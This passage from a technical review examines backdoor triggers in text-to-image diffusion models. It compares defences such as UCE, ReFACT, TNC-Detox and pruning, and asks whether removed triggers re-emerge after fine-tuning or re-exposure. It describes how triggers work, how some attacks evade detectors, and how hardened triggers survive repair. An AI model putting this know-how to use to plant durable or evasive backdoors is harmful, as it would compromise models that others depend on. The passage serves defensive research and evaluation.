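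On SDXL, TNC-Detox reduced both BadT2I backdoors to zero, EvilEdit from 65.1% to 5.5%, and the personalisation backdoor from 98.6% to 2.5%. FID rose by 0.06 to 6.35 points. Wang and colleagues did not test UCE or ReFACT on SDXL.

### Why removing a trigger can damage other images

Every word in a prompt passes through the same key and value matrices, so an edit aimed at one word can affect the others. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that methods like UCE vary in how well they isolate a concept without harming unrelated features.

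Sharing weights does not make heavy damage inevitable, however. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, measured what happened as they erased more and more artists with UCE:

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
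| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |

Erasing one artist caused no measurable loss of image quality, and erasing 100 raised the FID by less than a point, but erasing a single invisible character from the BadT2I model raised it by 89 points. The number of edits can't explain this difference, so the nature of the trigger probably does. Wang and colleagues also attribute the damage to the character's lack of meaning, and say this agrees with the T2IShield team's findings.

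UCE's formula suggests how a meaningless trigger could cause such damage. Suppose UCE has one trigger to erase and no list of concepts to preserve, only a general penalty of strength $\lambda$ on changing the matrix. If all vectors have length 1, the edit moves the output for a word with vector $t$ by a fraction

$$k=\frac{c_e\cdot t}{1+\lambda}$$

of the full change from the trigger to the harmless anchor, where $c_e$ is the trigger's vector. Take $\lambda=0.1$. The trigger itself moves 91% of the way. A word whose cosine with the trigger is 0.1 moves 9% of the way, but one whose cosine is 0.8 moves 73%. An artist's name has a fairly distinctive vector. An invisible character contributes little meaning of its own, so the encoder may give it a vector made up mostly of features that occur in every prompt. Erasing it would then disturb every prompt. Nobody appears to have measured these overlaps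 for BadT2I's trigger, so this is a plausible explanation and not an established one.

UCE's list of preserved concepts can limit this damage. When erasing artists from a set of 1,000, Gandikota and colleagues preserved all the others. Wang and colleagues don't say what they preserved, and a longer list might have made UCE perform better in their comparison.

ReFACT avoids the problem with the invisible character because it changes the encoder, not the shared matrices. Nobody uses the character to ask for anything, so ReFACT can give it a harmless meaning with almost no loss of image quality. The denoiser presumably still responds to the old vector as it learned to, which matters if someone trains the model again. A trigger that is a sentence is harder for ReFACT to remove, apparently because its meaning is spread over several tokens.

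Object swaps cause a different kind of damage. EvilEdit overwrites the link between "beautiful dog" and a dog, so the prompt produces a zebra. UCE removes the zebra by pointing the words at an empty prompt, but this can't bring back the dog because the empty prompt contains no information about it. The FID on triggered prompts was 134.46 before the repair and 116.13 after UCE, so the images were still far from what a clean model would draw. TNC-Detox lowered it to 60.09, because the reference images showed the model what a beautiful dog should look like.

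The trade-off between removing a trigger and preserving image quality nearly disappears when the trigger has no other use and the repair can change it without disturbing other words. It also shrinks when the defender can give the model a correct output to match, either from a clean reference model or from the model's own response to the clean prompt. It is worst when the trigger overlaps with ordinary prompts and the defender knows only what to remove.

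### Pruning a trigger made of meaning

SemBD is a difficult case because its trigger is a scene that users can describe in many ways. Chen and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

| Pruning ratio | ASR | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 27.06 | 24.49 | 0.42 |
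| 0.3 | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 | 0.59 |

Pruning harmed ordinary images well before it harmed the backdoor. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the FID had risen by more than three points, but the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Between 0.4 and 0.5, both the backdoor and image quality collapsed. The model also followed ordinary prompts poorly (CLIP score 17.36), so the backdoor may have failed largely because the model could no longer draw what any prompt described.

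The results beyond that point are irregular. A ratio of 0.7 gave much better images than 0.5 and still no successful triggers, so a defender who stopped at the first ratio that worked would have lost more image quality than necessary. The table seems to show only one pruned model at each ratio, so we can't know whether this would happen again.

Blind pruning is also cruder than Diff-Cleanse, which uses a reconstructed trigger to guide its pruning and then trains the model to recover. Chen and colleagues report no such training after pruning. Their results show that SemBD withstands simple pruning, but a better-informed repair might do less damage.

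TNC-Detox could in principle be such a repair, since it needs only a flagged prompt. But all 100 of its training prompts would describe the scene in the same words, and it is unknown whether the repair would carry over to other descriptions of a cat chasing a butterfly. Someone would also first have to show that TNC-Detect can flag the prompt.

### What the quality scores miss

A low success rate means that the attacker's target no longer appears, but the image may still not show what the user asked for. UCE reduced EvilEdit's success rate to 0.6%, but the high FID on triggered prompts showed that the model still wasn't generating the requested dog. The success rate and the FID on clean prompts, which are all that some papers report, would not reveal this failure.

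CLIP-IQA has a different weakness, which is that it rates how a picture looks without comparing it to the prompt or the original image. That is why training with only the first SKD-CAG term scored 0.6932, slightly above the random-noise variant's 0.6891, although it changed the pictures much more. Most scores in that comparison also rose after repair, and for the patch model some of the gain may have come from removing an ugly patch.

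LPIPS can again reveal changes that FID misses. After Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, the FID was within a point of the original and the CLIP score had dropped by only 1.24, but the same prompt and starting noise now gave a visibly different picture (LPIPS 0.30). The CLIP score also largely misses changes in anything the prompt doesn't mention.

A general set of prompts can also miss damage to a single concept. A repair that edits "beautiful dog" is likely to ruin images of ordinary dogs, but if *Backdoor Sentinel* measured FID for EvilEdit on the same dog-free prompts as its detection test, the score couldn't have reflected that damage.

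Scores based on a reference model can also mislead anyone who has fine-tuned a model for their own purposes. If a repair erased a furniture company's house style and made its model draw like plain Stable Diffusion v1.4, the FID would fall and the repair would look like an improvement. The risk is greater in the SDXL test, where the older v1.4 supplied the training images for a newer, more capable model.

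Wang and colleagues partly checked for this by using a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether the repaired v1.4 model could still imitate certain styles. The success rate fell from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for ukiyo-e prints. These losses are small, but the reference model can also produce all three styles. A style that exists only in the company's own fine-tuned model would be a harder test, because the reference images would not show it.

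## Which defences have been tested for lasting effect

Researchers usually test a repair straight after making it. The papers on SKD-CAG, Spatial Attention Unlearning and TNC-Detox contain no test of whether a removed trigger stays removed. The most direct evidence is a side result on pruning, in which the backdoor often came back. Studies of edited and erased models suggest that later training can undo some changes, but they don't show how often it restores a removed trigger.

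### Four tests and an attacker who knows the defence

A repair can disappoint in several ways. Take the furniture company whose model draws a red door when the prompt contains a snowflake.

- **Late removal.** The company fine-tunes the model on its catalogue before anyone repairs it. By then the backdoor may have faded or changed, and a method developed on fresh backdoors may miss part of it.
- **Hardened trigger.** The defender tries to remove a trigger that somebody trained to survive, as the designers of SleeperMark and PersGuard did for protective purposes.
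- **Further clean training.** After the repair, the company trains the model on a new catalogue without snowflakes. This is the test for re-emergence.
- **Re-exposure.** After the repair, a few pictures of red doors with snowflakes in their captions get into the training data. If the model relearns the trigger much faster than a model that never had a backdoor, the repair left something behind.

In each test, the attacker may also know the defence and design the backdoor to evade it. TNC-Detox, for example, starts from a prompt that a detector has flagged, so it does not repair a backdoor that the detector misses.

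For further clean training, a useful measure is how much of the lost success comes back:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{later}}-A_{\text{repaired}}}{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{repaired}}}$$

where each $A$ is an attack success rate. In the furniture example, the rate was 90% before the repair, 1% after it and 60% after the next catalogue, so $R=59/89$, or about 66%.

### What the papers report

In the table, "none found" means that no such test was found in the paper, and "not established" means it is unclear whether the paper contains one. The last column also includes attacks by other teams that made a trigger harder to find, whether or not they targeted that defence.

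| Defence | Late removal | Hardened trigger | Further clean training | Re-exposure | Adaptive or harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | not established | not established | not established | not established | failed against an invisible noise trigger |
| TERD (detection only) | not established | not established | does not apply | does not apply | less accurate on some weakened triggers |
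| Diff-Cleanse | not established | not established | backdoor stayed inactive after the method's own 40 epochs | not established | not established |
| T2IShield with editing | not established | not established | not established | not established | SemBD evaded its detector |
| SKD-CAG | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Spatial Attention Unlearning | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
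| TNC-Detox | none found | none found | none found | none found | detector tested, repair not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | does not apply | SleeperMark still passed in 93.4% to 99.2% of images | same as a longer run | not established | failed against an invisible noise trigger |
| Pruning | not established | not established | backdoor often returned after deletion of individual weights | not established | failed against an invisible noise trigger |

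Both results on training after pruning come from Jiang and colleagues' work on Diff-Cleanse. The results may differ because deleting scattered weights leaves most of each feature in place, so training that restores the feature for clean images also restores it for the trigger. Diff-Cleanse deletes whole channels, which leaves less of each feature to restore.

The result for whole channels is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when a user trains the repaired model. The 40 epochs of training are part of the defence and use a loss term that limits changes to the model's predictions, whereas a user would train on new pictures without that term.

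Wang and colleagues, who developed TNC-Detox, tested whether a stronger signal would revive the backdoor after their repair by putting the invisible-character trigger into the same prompt up to five times. The attack's success rate stayed at zero in almost every setting and reached only about 0.1% with five triggers. They also found that the repaired models' noise predictions changed just as smoothly with the trigger as without it. These results are some evidence that the repair did more than push the backdoor slightly below its activation threshold, but both checks used the repaired model without further training.

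*Sealing The Backdoor*, which introduced SKD-CAG, comes closest to testing for lasting effect when it repairs a model using half of a two-word trigger. That test shows how much the defender needs to know, not how long the repair lasts. Durability is hardly a question for Spatial Attention Unlearning, because the formula Jha and colleagues give leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### A benchmark without later training

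In the benchmark *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared nine attacks and four defences under common conditions, using DDPM on CIFAR-10 for noise triggers and Stable Diffusion v1.5 for prompt triggers. They planted a backdoor, applied a defence and measured the change. They did not train the model between the attack and the defence, or after the defence, so the benchmark does not test whether a defence's effect lasts through later training.

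Its results still matter here, because a repair that fails immediately has no lasting effect to test. Lin and colleagues report how much Elijah changed two scores for noise triggers. The table below adds those changes to the scores from before the defence. A higher error against the attacker's target image means a weaker backdoor, and a lower FID means better ordinary images.

| Attack | Target error before Elijah | After | FID before | After |
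|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 0.36 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 0.11 | 19.71 | 31.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.16 | 13.50 | 15.03 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | about 0.095 | 58.19 | 18.93 |

Elijah worked well on BadDiffusion with almost no harm to ordinary images. On TrojDiff it raised the error by only 0.04 and made ordinary images clearly worse, even though Lin and colleagues ran the removal for 500 epochs, compared with 11 for BadDiffusion. In An and colleagues' own tests, Elijah had reduced the success rate by at least 96%. The two papers use different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the benchmark results are less favourable.

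InviBackdoor is the attack with an invisible noise trigger, and its designers had already reported that Elijah failed against it. The benchmark results match this, with the target error unchanged to two decimal places. FID improved by 39 points, probably because Elijah also trains the model on clean images. That training repaired most of the damage the attack had done to ordinary images but left the backdoor in place, so judging the defence by image quality alone would have wrongly suggested that it worked.

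In a benchmark run by another team, TERD correctly classified all clean and triggered noise inputs for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, matching the results in its own paper. The benchmark's results for TERD don't include InviBackdoor.

Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield and a simple input filter, which replaces words in the prompt with synonyms, against prompt triggers that replace a dog with a cat in the image. They used GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, to check whether each picture showed the attacker's target and whether pictures from clean prompts matched the prompt. The figures after each defence are again the starting values plus the reported changes.

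| Attack | ASR before | ASR, T2IShield | ASR, synonyms | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, T2IShield | Clean accuracy, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 83.4% | 0% | 83.6% |
| BadT2I, object | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 84.3% | 0% | 84.2% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | – | 70.9% | 0% | – |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 83.0% | 0% | 83.2% |

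The T2IShield results do not show that it removes backdoors from usable models, even though the removal looks perfect. For all five attacks, the reported drops in clean accuracy equal the starting values to the last digit, which would mean that the edited models drew nothing that any prompt asked for. Either the editing ruined the models or something went wrong in the evaluation.

The synonym filter preserved clean accuracy but was unreliable, and it more than doubled the BadT2I attack's success rate. Lin and colleagues conclude that current defences perform poorly and that the field needs better ones.

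### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

T2IShield repairs a model by editing it, and EvilEdit plants a backdoor in much the same way. If fine-tuning undoes edits in general, it could therefore remove either the backdoor or the repair. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out both consequences in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, but none of the edits they tested involved a backdoor. They used UCE to reduce gender stereotypes and remove unsafe content, and ReFACT to change the look of an object or the person who fills a role.

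The models were Stable Diffusion v1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, though not every edit was tested on every model. The later training was full fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Most of it used 1,220 captioned *Naruto* pictures, and DreamBooth used its standard set of 30 subjects. The sample images show the new style, so the models did learn from this training.

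The paper by He and colleagues concludes that edits "generally fail to persist", but its figures for gender stereotypes support a milder conclusion. They generated 30 images for each of six professions and defined their score as the deviation from an equal split of men and women, with zero as parity. The edited model's scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.63, so the values look more like the share of one gender, with 0.5 as parity. The table gives the paper's averages and, for the second reading, the average distance from 0.5.

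| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Paper's average score | Average distance from 0.5 | Average change from the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.29 | – |
| Edited with UCE | 0.55 | 0.05 | – |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.115 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.115 |
| Edited, then DreamBooth | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

On either reading, most of the edit's effect survived. Some of the change may be due to chance. With 30 images, a share near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Two independent samples from an unchanged model would differ by about ten points on average, close to the 11.5-point change that He and colleagues measured for three of the four training methods. If they reused the same starting noise for each model, chance would explain less of the change.

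He and colleagues tested 90 edits to objects and roles and report that all four training methods weakened them. They also conclude that DoRA reverses edits most strongly and that UCE's edits last better than ReFACT's, but both comparisons are confounded. DoRA ran with an optimiser that keeps raising its learning rate, which may explain its stronger effect. UCE and ReFACT were used for different tasks, and He and colleagues applied LoRA and DoRA only to the text encoder, where ReFACT makes its edits. These two methods therefore never changed the denoiser's cross-attention, where UCE makes its edits.

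This detail also affects what the results mean for removed triggers. Suppose an attacker's edit $E_a$ and a repair $E_r$ are both in the same cross-attention matrix $W$, and $t$ is the trigger's vector. A successful repair cancels the attack:

$$(W+E_a+E_r)\,t\approx Wt\qquad\text{because}\qquad E_r\,t\approx -E_a\,t$$

Later training that adds a change $D$ to the matrix moves the output by $Dt$. Training on clean data has no particular tendency to move the output towards the attacker's target, so the backdoor probably would not return. Weight decay shrinks the backdoor and repair edits by the same factor, so they still cancel. But if the user trains the text encoder, the trigger produces a new vector $t'$, and edits that cancel at $t$ need not cancel at $t'$. A repair in the denoiser might therefore survive full training of the denoiser but fail after light training of the encoder. This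 prediction treats a single layer in isolation, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Whether an edit lasts also depends on how often the training data mentions the edited words. Captions of *Naruto* characters probably mention people often, so training on them could easily disturb an edit to how the model draws a lawyer or a farmer. Captions rarely contain a trigger, so the figures from He and colleagues may overstate how quickly fine-tuning would undo the repair of a rare trigger, and how much a user can rely on fine-tuning to weaken a malicious edit. Their advice to edit again after fine-tuning is still sensible, provided someone first checks whether the old edit works.

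### Erased concepts that come back

Stronger evidence for re-emergence comes from concept erasure. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) studies models that undergo harmless fine-tuning after a concept has been erased. In one case, MACE erased the concept "automobile" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. After fine-tuning, the model generated an automobile from the prompt "A photo of an airplane".

The paper also varied the amount of training after MACE had erased ten celebrities, and found that the celebrities came back more often with more samples and with more steps. They came back in 16% of cases after 1,000 LoRA steps on 50 training samples, and in 12% after 20 steps on 250 samples. The erasure may never have fully blocked some of these faces, since Grebe and colleagues found that an erased celebrity's own name could still produce the right face in several percent of images.

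These results show that low scores after erasure don't guarantee low scores after a little more training, even with LoRA. How well they predict whether a removed trigger will return depends on what the trigger produced and how the defender removed it. Clean data can bring back an erased celebrity's face because ordinary pictures of people train the same features that draw it, and ordinary captions train the same vectors that the celebrity's name uses. Clean data has no similar way to reconnect an invisible character in the prompt to a patch in the corner of the image.

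The comparison is closer when a repair erased the target along with the trigger, or when the trigger is made of ordinary words. SemBD's trigger words "cat", "butterfly" and "garden" all occur in normal captions, so later training could rebuild parts of the response without the whole trigger ever appearing. The comparison is also closer when a repair blocks one route to the backdoor but leaves the rest intact, as ReFACT probably does with an invisible character. If later training moves the character's vector back towards its old position, the backdoor could return.

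### Relearning from a few examples

Researchers studied re-exposure in image classifiers before they studied it in image generators. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored classifiers until attacks rarely succeeded, then trained the repaired classifiers on a very small number of triggered samples. The classifiers quickly relearned the backdoor. Min and colleagues explain that the repairs had left the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, and they propose a repair that moves the weights further away.

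A rough calculation suggests that some repairs to image generators also make only small changes to the weights. TNC-Detox trains for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 with Adam, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so the whole repair can move a weight by up to about 0.00025. In the BackdoorDM settings, BadT2I plants its patch in 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which could move a weight by up to about 0.02 if the optimiser behaves similarly. The attack could therefore move each weight about 80 times as far as the repair, and so could a user's later fine-tuning at the same settings.

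A small change in the right direction may be enough, so distance alone doesn't prove that a repair is fragile. Relearning a backdoor is also far simpler for a classifier, which only has to switch to one wrong label, than for an image generator, which has to produce a picture. However, the generator can usually still draw the target, such as a cat or a zebra, and then it only has to relearn the link from the trigger. The classifier result is a good reason to run the test on diffusion models, but they may relearn backdoors at a different speed.

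### A protocol that would settle the matter

A direct test would start with at least three kinds of backdoor, stored in the text encoder, in cross-attention and throughout the denoiser, plus a harmless hardened trigger such as SleeperMark's. Each should work reliably before the experiment begins. Testers would then compare five versions of the same model, giving them the same later training wherever the design calls for it:

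| Version | Backdoor | Before the repair | Repair | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | no | – | no | false hits, and how fast a model learns the trigger from nothing |
| Unrepaired | yes | – | no | retention |
| Repaired at once | yes | – | yes | re-emergence |
| Repaired late | yes | clean fine-tuning | yes | whether removal still works on a used model |
| Sham repair | no | – | yes | damage and later changes caused by the repair itself |

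The later training should include LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with and without the text encoder, because whether a repair in the denoiser holds may depend on the encoder. One dataset should be unrelated to the trigger and its target, and another should contain related pictures, such as cats for a backdoor that draws cats. Testers should measure at several points up to at least 10,000 steps, the length of the BadT2I retention test. A single final reading is not enough, as VillanDiffusion's late drop during fine-tuning shows. At each point, testers should also confirm that the model is learning its new subject.

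The re-exposure test would train the repaired model and the clean control on the same few triggered pictures. If both need 500 steps before the trigger works half the time, the repair has probably removed whatever let the backdoored model learn the trigger faster. If the repaired model needs 20 steps and the control needs 500, much of the backdoor is still there, even if the success rate after the repair was zero.

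The number of images matters as much as the number of steps. If none of the test images shows the backdoor, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% with 100 images, but only about 0.3% with 1,000. Tests also need several training runs with different random seeds, because thousands of images from one model can't show whether the defence will hold in another run. The same judge should score every stage. In BackdoorDM, an image classifier put EvilEdit's success rate at 37.1% and GPT-4o put it at 61.1%, so changing judges partway through a test could make a backdoor seem to have returned.

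Finally, a separate team should have the defence's code and a fixed budget to design backdoors against it, and the results should include the worst case as well as the average. A repair such as TNC-Detox takes only minutes, so most of the time would go to the later training and to generating enough images to measure its effect.
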